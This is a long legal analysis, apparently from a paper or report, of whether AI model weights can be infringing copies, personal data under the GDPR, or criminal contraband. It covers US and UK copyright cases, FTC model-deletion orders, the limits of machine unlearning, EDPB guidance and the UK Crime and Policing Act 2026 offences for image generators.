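Getty's reading of section 27(3) would make a model's status depend on whether its training was lawful, or would have been lawful if done in the UK. Several US courts have now ruled on training, but their rulings don't settle a model's status in the same way.

If a court holds that training was fair use, the author can no longer argue that the model is unlawful because of how it was made, but could still claim that it contains a copy of the work. If a court holds that training infringed copyright, the developer is liable for the copies it made, but the finished model is not automatically an infringing copy, because US copyright law has no equivalent of section 27(3). The author would still have to show that the model is a copy or a derivative work, or persuade the court to order its destruction as a remedy.

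In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup treated training a model on books and keeping a library of pirated books as separate uses. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. Alsup held that training its Claude models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. His ruling against the library therefore did not extend to the models. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated books.

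Alsup also assumed, because the authors alleged it, that the models had retained compressed copies of their books. That didn't change his conclusion, but the authors hadn't alleged that any infringing text reached users, and Anthropic had filters to stop it. The ruling therefore gives some support for excusing memorized text in a closed-weight model, but less for an open-weight one, whose users can remove the filters. He also didn't analyse the weights as separate copies.

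Two days later Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*, but for different reasons. He considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries in light of their purpose, training Llama, and found both the downloads and the training fair use. Meta's expert could not get more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books out of the models. Chhabria stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and presented too little evidence, and that his ruling covered only those 13 authors.

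He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, because a model can flood the market with new works that compete with the ones it learned from. Oddly, this argument makes the legality of copying during training depend on what people later produce with the model. If two developers copied the same books in the same way, but only one developer's model produced saleable novels, only that developer would be likely to lose in court.

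The closest American case to a claim based purely on how a model was made is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, trained a search tool with material based on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service adds to court opinions. The tool answered questions by finding opinions and didn't show users the headnotes. In 2025 a Delaware federal court rejected Ross's fair use defence, partly because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also rejected the defence in September 2026.

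Ross therefore lost even though users never saw Westlaw's headnotes. But Ross's wrong was copying the headnotes, which doesn't make its search tool a copy of them. It is unclear how much the decision will matter for chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

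### Taking Model B abroad

Suppose the developer trained Model B on pirated books in California, and the model retains none of their text. The authors have a good claim over the pirated copies, at least on Alsup's approach. They may also have a claim over the training, depending on the judge and what they can prove about the market for their books. Neither claim makes the weights a derivative work, so the drive in the safe is lawful.

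The developer now takes the drive to London to sell copies of the model. Under the High Court's ruling in Getty's case, the model is still lawful because its weights have never contained the books. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law won't reach AI companies that train abroad. That is true of a claim based on how a model was made, although a model that had memorized a novel might still be an infringing copy when it arrived. British companies that train abroad are also beyond the reach of a claim over training. Stability is an English company, and Getty still had to drop that claim because it couldn't show that any training had taken place in the UK.

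If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's reading, the drive could become an infringing copy on arrival. A court would have to imagine the same training taking place in the UK, where the text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research by people with lawful access to the works. A commercial developer using pirated books would meet neither condition. If the developer knew this, it would infringe copyright by keeping the drive in a London office for business, even if it never ran the model. A student who downloaded the weights for private use would not be liable for importing them.

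The developer could avoid the problem by leaving the weights in California and letting British customers use them through a website. Popple and Acton describe this as a possible workaround for Stability even if it loses the appeal. A win for Getty would therefore mostly affect open-weight models, while companies that keep their weights on foreign servers could keep selling access to models made in the same way.

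Authors can also pursue the copying under the law of the country where it happened. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty has a parallel case against Stability in the US. English courts can sometimes hear claims under foreign copyright law. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), a dispute over *Star Wars* stormtrooper helmets, the UK Supreme Court held that English courts could decide whether a defendant based in England had infringed American copyright. But a developer facing such a claim under American law could rely on fair use.

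The EU has tried to address offshore training by regulating the company that supplies the model. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to its preamble, this duty applies wherever the training takes place. Lawyers dispute how far a preamble can extend copyright rules to copying in another country. If the duty does cover training abroad, the developer of Model B would have it whether it offered downloads or only a website. The developer could be fined for a breach, but the breach would not by itself make copies of the model on other people's computers infringing.

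## Orders to destroy a model

A developer who broke the law while training a model may have to delete it, even if copyright law doesn't treat the model as an infringing copy. American regulators have demanded this since 2019, under the names "model deletion" and "algorithmic disgorgement", and copyright owners now ask courts for it too. (European data protection authorities have erasure powers of their own, and the EU AI Act provides for recalls.)

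A deletion order binds a particular company because of what that company did. It generally doesn't apply to an identical file held by someone who isn't a party to the case. An order to destroy a model therefore doesn't usually imply that the model itself was illegal, as contraband is.

### What section 503 allows

While a case is pending, section 503 of the Copyright Act (U.S. Code, *Remedies for infringement*, 2024) lets a court impound copies that the owner claims someone made or used in violation of copyright. In its final judgment, the court may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies that did violate it. Both powers also cover master tapes and other articles used to make such copies.

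According to the congressional committee report on the section, the words "made or used" let a court deal with articles that were lawfully made and acquired but then used to infringe, for instance by renting them out. So even in copyright law, a destruction order doesn't prove that the article was unlawful from the start.

Weights that aren't a copy of a novel might still be an article for making copies. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that section 503 plausibly permits a court to order the destruction of a model that people can use to generate copyrighted material. A plaintiff could therefore get a model destroyed without showing that the weights are a copy. Model B, which learned from pirated books but can't reproduce them, seems safe from destruction on either ground.

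Lemley and Cooper say that if a model is a copy, courts can presumably issue injunctions and order its destruction as well as award damages, though they see good reasons of fairness not to destroy models. Plaintiffs have still asked for destruction. The *New York Times*, for example, wants the court to destroy all GPT and other language models that incorporate its articles, along with the training sets. Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, suggests that plaintiffs may seek stronger remedies simply to force negotiations.

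Under Section 503, a court "may" order destruction, and courts apply the usual test for a permanent injunction. They ask whether the plaintiff has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate, how the hardships to each side compare, and what the public interest requires. The committee report adds that a court could have the articles sold or given to the plaintiff to avoid needless waste, but giving OpenAI's models to a newspaper would hardly be more proportionate than deleting them.

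The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded and the copies made from them, but Anthropic kept its Claude models. Judge Alsup had already held that training them was fair use, so the authors had no ruling to support a demand that the models be destroyed. IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI* links the deletion requirement to section 503 and reports that Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, hopes such terms will make developers think twice.

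### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, first ordered a company to delete algorithms in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The FTC found that the firm had used deception to collect data from tens of millions of Facebook users and profile voters. The firm's partner had told users of an app that it wouldn't collect identifiable information, but the app collected their Facebook IDs.

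The FTC's *Final Order*, issued in November 2019, gave the firm ten days to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated from it, even in part. The firm also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. It had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never responded to the complaint, so nobody contested the FTC's authority to demand this.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, was still in business when it settled with the FTC in 2021. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It had also combined millions of users' facial images with public datasets to develop facial recognition technology, which it used in the app and sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without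 consent, and any facial recognition models developed with users' photos or videos.

In 2022 the FTC went further against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. According to the FTC, their weight-loss app had collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. But *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that the FTC neither identified such an algorithm nor alleged that one existed. The order therefore can't have rested on a finding that a model was unlawful.

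The legal basis for these orders is thin. The first two cases rested on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the third on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Wilf-Townsend found no statute that deals specifically with model deletion. There were also no court rulings on it, because the companies generally settle. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that one section of the FTC Act doesn't let the agency recover money from wrongdoers. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion orders survive that decision, since they take no money and only restrict a company's future conduct.

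The Rite Aid case comes closest to condemning a technology for what it did. The pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as criminals. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using such systems. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how this remedy has spread beyond cases of unlawfully collected data. Even so, the order determined which algorithms had to be deleted by the images used to develop them, not by their error rate.

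The FTC has not used the remedy consistently. Its 2023 order against the camera maker Ring did not require deletion where it was technically infeasible. That year the agency also let Amazon keep voice models already trained on children's recordings and only restricted future training. Between 2024 and January 2025 it ordered deletion in its cases against Avast, X-Mode, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics.

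A model can be deleted without any finding against it, as a 2026 case shows. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in breach of OkCupid's privacy policy. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the March settlement with the FTC prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting how they handle data. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them. Clarifai didn't say how long it had used the models before deleting them.

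### One bad item among millions

Wilf-Townsend mainly objects to the phrase "in whole or in part", which amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule. Deleting a model makes sense when most of its value came from unlawful data, as was probably true of Cambridge Analytica's. But under the same wording, a large language model would have to be deleted if its training data included a single unlawfully obtained blog post of 500 words. Even Shakespeare's complete works, at about 1.18 million tokens, would make up only about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens GPT-4 was reportedly trained on.

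A rule like that also lets every claimant threaten the whole company, however little the claim is worth. Wilf-Townsend compares the developer to a builder who unknowingly puts the edge of a building on a neighbour's land. Courts have usually refused to order demolition when the intrusion is small and very expensive to remove, and have made the builder pay instead. A court considering model deletion should likewise first estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. Even if the share is small, deletion might be right when the developer knowingly broke the law, or when the model will keep causing serious harm that no milder remedy can prevent.

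*Position* (2026) makes the opposite case. If a developer only has to delete the source files after training, it keeps what it gained from them, and taking data without permission becomes a sensible business decision. This is a good argument against deleting only the data, but a weaker one for destroying the model, because a large enough payment would also remove the profit. Still, Wilf-Townsend concedes that existing damages rules may not produce payments that large, and that a company may keep using a harmful model after paying.

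The estimate of value also depends on who is suing. One novelist's books contribute almost nothing to a large model, but all the books in its training data together may contribute a lot. A class action could therefore justify a remedy that none of its members could justify alone.

Deleting a model also hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital or software company that has built its work around it. In a private case, a plaintiff who wins can sell the developer the right to keep the model, which limits the loss. Wilf-Townsend notes that a public agency may not see such a deal as legitimate.

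*The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that outsiders can't readily confirm that a company has deleted a model, because people can copy weights quickly and further training can make a descendant hard to recognise. The order against Everalbum relied on a sworn statement. With an open-weight model, the developer can truthfully swear that it has deleted its own copy while thousands of other copies remain in use. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) found it unclear how the FTC would treat a company ordered to delete a model it had already released.

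### Does unlearning remove anything?

Filters, licences and retraining are all less drastic than destroying a model, but machine unlearning sounds like the ideal remedy because it is meant to remove the offending work and leave the rest intact. The most thorough method is to retrain the model without the work, which is very expensive for a leading model. Most methods try to get a similar result cheaply by adjusting the finished weights. A common one reverses the training step by replacing the weights θ with θ + η∇L(θ), where L is the loss on the unwanted text and η is the step size. Ordinary training subtracts the last term instead of adding it. The reversed step makes the model less likely to produce the text, and some ordinary training on other texts protects the model's abilities.

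Unlearning can make a text less likely without removing it. Suppose it lowers the probability of each correct token in a 50-token passage from 0.99 to 0.9. The passage then appears in about one random run in 200, down from more than half, so an expert who tried twenty times would probably not see it. But every correct token is still the most likely one, so anyone who turns off the randomness will get the passage on the first try.

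Rounding a model's weights can also bring back text it was made to forget. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers rounded each weight to four bits, as people often do to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding largely undid the change.

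Lemley and Cooper cite experiments from March 2026 in which researchers trained language models further on some books and could then extract other copyrighted books, which the models had memorized earlier. The experiments show that a model can stop reproducing a book while still retaining it, though they didn't test unlearning. Higa writes in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* that there is no universally accepted way to measure whether unlearning has worked, so a court that ordered it would also have to choose a test.

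### A model with three songs in it

Suppose an American court finds that a closed-weight language model contains the lyrics of three songs and rejects the developer's fair use defence. At 400 tokens each, the lyrics come to 1,200 tokens. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the lyrics make up about one in every 12 billion of them. At three bits per token, they take up about 450 bytes of a file of many gigabytes.

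Destroying the model would remove those 450 bytes along with everything else in it. That would be hard to justify unless the developer had acted in bad faith and no milder remedy would work.

A filter would stop users from seeing the lyrics, but it wouldn't change the model file. The developer would make another infringing copy whenever it put the model on a new server, unless the court considered lyrics that nobody can access too trivial to matter. The Munich court, which prohibited Suno from reproducing songs in its model, would presumably find a filter insufficient.

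**Unlearning** would change the file, perhaps enough that the model would no longer count as a copy under Lemley and Cooper's test. The songwriters' expert should be allowed to check that the lyrics are gone by rounding the weights and training the model further. The developer would also have to delete the old version, including any back-up, because it would still infringe.

**Retraining** is more reliable, provided the developer finds every web page that quotes the songs. The court might let the old model run behind a filter in the meantime. It could also apply the order only to the next model, much as the FTC did with Amazon.

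A licence would make the copies lawful without changing the model's weights. Lemley and Cooper's objection that developers don't know which works to license no longer applies once a court has named three. The songwriters could demand an enormous fee if the alternative were destroying the model, so the court would do better to refuse destruction and set the payment itself. That payment and a filter seem the most sensible result for this model.

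If the developer had released the weights, the filter would be useless, and unlearning or retraining would only produce a cleaner version that people could choose not to download. A licence could cover the copies already in circulation, but only if it extended to everyone who had one. Otherwise the songwriters would have to find those people and sue them separately.

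## Is a model personal data?

Under EU privacy law, a developer may need a legal justification just to keep a model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any processing of personal data, including storage. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If a model's weights hold such information, anyone who stores, copies or publishes them needs one of the GDPR's legal bases, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the interests of the person the data is about don't override.

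Being personal data wouldn't make a model illegal to hold, since companies lawfully hold millions of phone numbers. But the holder would have to tell people about the data and answer requests to see, correct or erase it, which is hard to do with a file nobody can read.

### Hamburg: no personal data in the weights

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection argued that a language model stores no personal data. The commissioner reasoned that a model processes the name "Mia Müller" as fragments called tokens ("M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller"), and that training only adjusts how such fragments relate to each other. In some contexts, for example, "ller" is more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). The commissioner thinks that neither the fragments nor the statistical links between them point to a particular person or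 something that person owns, unlike the data in the EU Court's earlier cases on personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers.

A text file with Mia Müller's phone number in it is plainly personal data, but this argument would imply that it isn't, because the file consists of numbers that stand for letters and no single letter is about her. The commissioner distinguishes models from encrypted files because the right key restores an encrypted file completely, whereas nothing restores a model's whole training set. That is true, but someone who wants one phone number doesn't need the rest of the training set.

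The commissioner also argues that identifying people from a model takes too much effort. Under the Court's case law, a person is identifiable only if this can be done lawfully and without disproportionate time, money and labour. The commissioner argues that extracting training data takes expertise, may be illegal in Germany, and requires access to the training data to check that the output isn't made up. The commissioner adds that the $200 spent on the word-repeating attack on ChatGPT paid only for its 25 million queries, not for the experts or for comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

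This is a better argument, but it can't rule out that some language models store personal data, because the effort required differs between models and changes as methods improve. Checking an answer can also be easy, since anyone who gets a phone number out of a model can ring it.

Hamburg's view is an output theory applied to privacy, and it has large practical consequences. A company could store a model on its own server without any data protection duties. People could demand correction or erasure only of inputs and outputs, and a developer's unlawful training would not affect anyone who used the model later. The commissioner notes that the Danish authority took a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

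Others were unconvinced. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, expressing dismay. California has since amended its privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), wrote when launching a consultation that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

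### The European Data Protection Board: it depends on the model

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), at Ireland's request. In its view, models designed to supply personal data, such as a voice generator tuned to mimic one person, can't be anonymous. In other models, the EDPB thinks personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and whether it does has to be decided case by case.

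A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both assessments take account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need stronger protection against extracting or obtaining personal data than one that only a company's employees can access.

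The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. This test is very strict, because a model that retains nothing about nearly everyone in its training data may still fail it if one person's details appeared on hundreds of web pages.

Output filters help only with the requirement about queries. The developer must also document its claim that the model is anonymous. Successful tests are evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested, and a developer whose documents don't persuade the authority may be in breach for that reason alone.

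The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". National authorities, including Hamburg's, are supposed to take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion, but the opinion and the Hamburg paper are both general guidance and do not rule on any particular model.

### What unlawful training does to later use

The EDPB says that if a developer trained a model on personal data without a legal basis, an authority can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so the authority should consider the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and whether a milder measure, such as retraining, would be enough. This is closer to Wilf-Townsend's approach to deletion than to the FTC's "in whole or in part".

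The EDPB then considers three situations in which someone goes on to use the model.

In one scenario, the model still contains personal data and its developer keeps using it. If an authority orders the developer to delete that data, the developer can't go on processing it. Otherwise, the effect of the unlawful training depends on the facts. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it when the authority weighs that interest against people's rights.

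In another of the EDPB's scenarios, a different company uses such a model. The EDPB says the company should first check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, and should check more thoroughly if its own use is risky. This differs sharply from the position of Hamburg's data protection authority, which would leave the developer solely responsible.

In the remaining situation, the privacy equivalent of Model B, the developer trained the model unlawfully, but the model is anonymous by the time anyone uses it. In the EDPB's view, the GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. An authority can still take measures against the developer over the training, and the EDPB refers to the same list of measures, which includes erasing the model. A developer might therefore have to delete a model that contains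 no personal data, while other people could lawfully keep their copies.

The EDPB's opinion leaves out sensitive data, such as health information, which may be its most serious gap. The opinion cites a 2023 ruling in which the EU Court held that when sensitive and ordinary data are collected together and can't be separated at that point, processing the set is prohibited if it contains even one sensitive item, unless an exception applies. If courts treated a model's weights as such a set, one memorized medical record could make the whole file unlawful to store.

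### Personal data for one holder and not another

Whether data is personal can depend on who has it. *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) concerned the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the agency invited comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It gave 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a random code in place of each commenter's name. Only the agency could match the codes to the names. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

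The EU Court's summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out three holdings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the recipient may have no way to identify anyone. But the agency's duty to inform people depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could.

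The law firm Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025) describes earlier guidance under which data could be personal if anyone, even an outsider, had the means to identify people. The Court was interpreting a regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way.

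After the ruling, someone who downloads a model can argue that it isn't personal data in their hands. But the holding about opinions makes Hamburg's position harder to defend, because if a model can recite someone's forum post, that post relates to its author regardless of the post's purpose.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission tried to make the GDPR's definition of personal data depend on who holds the information. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have made information non-personal for anyone without reasonable means of identifying the person. Under a draft recital in the Council's working document *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), if such information were passed to someone who could identify the person, it would become personal data only for that recipient.

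Under a rule like that, an AI model could have had one status on its developer's servers and another on a customer's. In 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS (the supervisor from the Banco Popular case) urged lawmakers to reject the new definition because it went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

The member states dropped it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that they also opposed a new article permitting AI training on the basis of legitimate interest. But a September draft restored a provision on the subject, according to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. Under that draft, coded data also isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual.

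The Council settled its position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for replacing names with codes. Rudl (2026) adds in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, subject to people's right to object. Parliament expects its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only then. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

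So the definition of personal data will probably survive, and the dispute over whether it covers model weights will probably continue. A clearer legal basis for training would make that dispute less important, because fewer models would have been trained unlawfully. But people could still ask a developer to erase what a model retains about them.

### One right answer in 500

Suppose a model is asked for the phone number of a private person called Anna Weber and answers correctly once in every 500 tries. If eight digits of the number are unpredictable, a random guess would be right once in 100 million tries. The model is right 200,000 times as often, so its weights must hold some information about her.

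A stranger would need about 350 tries for a 50% chance of seeing Weber's number, and about 1,500 for a 95% chance. At the price of the ChatGPT attack, 1,500 queries would cost about one cent. If the wrong numbers are random, the stranger could also recognise the right one without the training data, because hardly any wrong number would come up twice in 5,000 tries, while Weber's should come up about ten times.

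Someone who holds the weights may not need to repeat the question. A probability of one in 500 over eight digits is equivalent to about 46% per digit. If the remaining probability is spread over the other nine digits, the correct digit is the most likely one at each step, so turning off the randomness produces the number on the first try.

**The developer** has the weights and can check the phone number against its training data. Hamburg's view is that the developer has duties only when the number appears in an output. Under the EDPB's view, the likelihood of extraction is hard to call insignificant, so the developer needs a legal basis to keep the weights. Legitimate interest might well provide one, especially if a filter keeps the number from users. Weber could object or ask for erasure, but an authority would be unlikely to order the developer to destroy a large model over one phone number.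 It would more likely accept a filter for now and require the developer to leave the number out of the next model.

**The downloader** is a company that uses the model to summarise contracts. It can cite the Banco Popular ruling, but its position is weaker than Deloitte's. Deloitte couldn't identify anyone without a list that the agency kept to itself, while this company needs only the weights and Weber's name to get the number. Its better argument comes from the Swiss law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, which treats the prompt as the key to the memorized data. The test for each use of the model is then whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter that prompt. Nobody summarising contracts has a reason to ask for Weber's number. A debt collector with the same file might well ask for it, so for the debt collector the file would be personal data.

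The EDPB's test is less favourable to the contract company because it also covers what other people might do, including outsiders who get access to the model without permission. The company's position would be even weaker if it offered the model through a public chatbot. The GDPR does not apply to a student who runs the model at home for purely personal purposes.

But the developer can't rely on the contract company's lack of interest. Under the Court's reasoning about the duty to inform, the developer should judge its duties before it publishes the weights, based on what it can do itself. If an authority later orders it to erase the number, it must normally notify everyone who received the data, and it may not know who they are.

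### Likelihood and copyright's functional test

The EDPB's test resembles the one Lemley and Cooper expect American copyright courts to use. Under that test, a model contains a copy of a work if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Neither test depends on how the file stores the information, and a model's status under both can change as extraction methods improve.

Copyright and the GDPR protect different things, however. Copyright doesn't cover a phone number, so Weber's number could make the model personal data but never an infringing copy. Llama 3.1 70B holds nearly all of *1984*, which could make the model an infringing copy but not personal data, because the book is fiction by a dead author and the GDPR protects only the living. The same weights may also be personal data for the debt collector but not for the contract company, whereas a drive with a novel on it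 holds a copy no matter who owns the drive.

Accuracy matters less in data protection too. The EDPB counts inaccurate inferences a model makes about a person as personal data, so a wrong number attributed to Weber might count. Taken literally, this could make almost every general chatbot personal data, since most will produce some claim about a named person if prompted persistently. Hamburg's distinction between stored and newly generated text is useful here, and control tests from memorization research offer a way to apply it. If the model produces made-up numbers just as readily for people who were never in its training data, a wrong answer about Weber doesn't show that the weights hold anything about her.

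The burden of proof also differs. In a copyright case, an author has to prove that a model contains a novel, whereas under the GDPR the developer has to show that its model is anonymous. A data protection authority can investigate the model itself, even if a filter screens its outputs.

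## Models that it is a crime to possess

Contraband is anything that it is a crime to possess, such as heroin or an indecent photograph of a child. The prosecution must show that the defendant had it and, depending on the offence, knew what it was, but not that anyone used it or came to harm. A developer whose model contains contraband can't seek a licence for it, as it could for a novel, or look for a legal basis to keep it, as it could for a phone number.

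Contraband laws protect the public and usually apply in private homes as well as offices. Copyright infringement, by contrast, wrongs a particular owner, who can sell permission or choose not to pursue the matter, and neither US nor UK copyright law forbids merely keeping an infringing copy in private.

Legislatures keep adding to the material that it is a crime to possess. Powell reported in *MOJ circular* in November 2026 that English law now forbids possessing pornography that depicts strangulation. Such material is illegal because of its contents. A model is harder to ban on that ground, since it may not contain any forbidden pictures. The UK has nevertheless passed a law making it a crime to possess an image generator adapted specifically to make child abuse images, such as Model D.

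### The British offence

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates two related offences for England and Wales. The first is making or adapting a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images or in helping someone to create them. The second is possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. Neither offence requires that an image exist, so a person who downloads a generator made for that use but never runs it still commits the second.

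A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. With this definition Parliament settled in advance the kind of question the High Court had to decide in Getty's case, which was whether a downloaded file could be an "article". Weights are information in electronic form, and so is a small adapter that modifies them. A website that runs the model on its own servers is a service, so a supplier can't avoid the offence by not releasing the weights. The images covered are photographs, realistic imitations of photographs and some other pictures, such as drawings.

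The possession offence contains no word like "knowingly" or "intending". People charged with possessing or supplying a generator have a defence if they prove that they neither knew what it was nor had cause to suspect it. This defence doesn't apply to making a generator, presumably because it is hard to make something for a purpose without knowing what it is. There is also a defence for people who prove that they received a generator without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

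The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Directors and managers who consent to a company's offence are also guilty, and the offence covers what British nationals and companies do abroad. A site that stores users' files is not liable if it didn't know that a file was a generator and promptly removes it on finding out. This exemption matters for sites like Hugging Face, where anyone can upload an adapted model.

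The Act has further defences for police work and other crime prevention, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the online safety regulator. None is written for AI developers. Even before this Act, anyone who tested whether an ordinary model would produce abuse images risked making one. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* reports that developers therefore could not carry out such tests. While the bill was before Parliament, the government tabled an amendment that would let it authorise chosen bodies, including developers and child protection organisations, to test models and check their safeguards.

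The offence may not yet be in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, dates the Act to 29 April 2026 and notes that only certain provisions started on 29 June. In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the image-generator sections, including matching ones for Scotland and Northern Ireland, as "prospective". The November circular that Powell describes announces that four other sections are starting and doesn't mention these. Once the offence begins, people who adapted a model earlier probably won't be guilty of making it, because English criminal law rarely punishes acts retrospectively, but they will be guilty of possessing it if they keep it.

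### Purpose, adaptation or capability?

The most important words in the offence are "made or adapted for use". If Parliament had banned anything *capable* of creating abuse images, the offence would have covered many ordinary image generators and everyone who has downloaded one. It would not have covered someone who keeps Model D on a drive with no plans to run it if Parliament had instead banned possessing any image generator with intent to make such images.

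The offence depends on the purpose of whoever made or adapted the model, so two identical files could have different legal status. Suppose one person adapts a model for lawful adult pornography, and it turns out to be good at producing illegal images too. Another person arrives at exactly the same weights while trying to produce illegal images. Only the second person has made a prohibited generator. Anyone who downloads a copy of the second file possesses a prohibited generator, whatever they want it for, but the offence doesn't cover possessing a copy of the first.

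A general model that people could misuse in the same way is therefore lawful to possess, provided nobody made it for that use. This is true even if its holder intends to misuse it, although that person commits a separate offence on making an image. Another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to provide or help run an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse, with a maximum sentence of ten years. A company that put an ordinary image model on a website with that intention could be guilty, even though the same weights would be lawful on anyone else's server.

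The hard cases are models made to generate anything at all. The Act doesn't require that generating abuse images be a model's main purpose. A developer who strips every restriction from a model and advertises that it will draw whatever users ask for has arguably made it partly to generate abuse images. The developer will reply that knowing some customers use a product this way isn't the same as making it for that use. This reply is convincing for a big general model, but much less so for one whose developer promotes it on a forum where people trade abuse images.

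The same Act applies a different test to written guidance. A new Scottish offence covers possession of any item that "contains advice or guidance" about abusing children or creating abuse images, and defines an item as anything in which information is recorded. The offence makes an item illegal because of what it contains, much as copyright law does. A prosecutor could try to argue that a general language model contains such guidance if someone can extract it. The court would then have to decide whether that counts as containing it, as judges in Munich did with song lyrics. Ordinary users of the model would have little to fear, because the offence has a defence of "legitimate reason", which the image-generator offence lacks.

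### "Nudify" tools and the European Union

Parliament treated tools that make fake intimate pictures of people less severely. The section of the Act that covers them, *Purported intimate image generators*, criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing for use as such a generator. It doesn't list possession. In the amended law, the section is titled "Making or supplying purported intimate image generators". The Home Office's police guidance of the same name, published in October 2026, covers this and three related sections.

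The supply offence for intimate images seems to be worded more broadly in one respect than the offence for abuse images, which requires that the thing was made for a bad purpose. It may be enough to supply a thing "for use as" a generator of intimate images, which could include an ordinary image model that the supplier sells for undressing people in photos. But a customer who merely keeps the tool commits no offence under that section.

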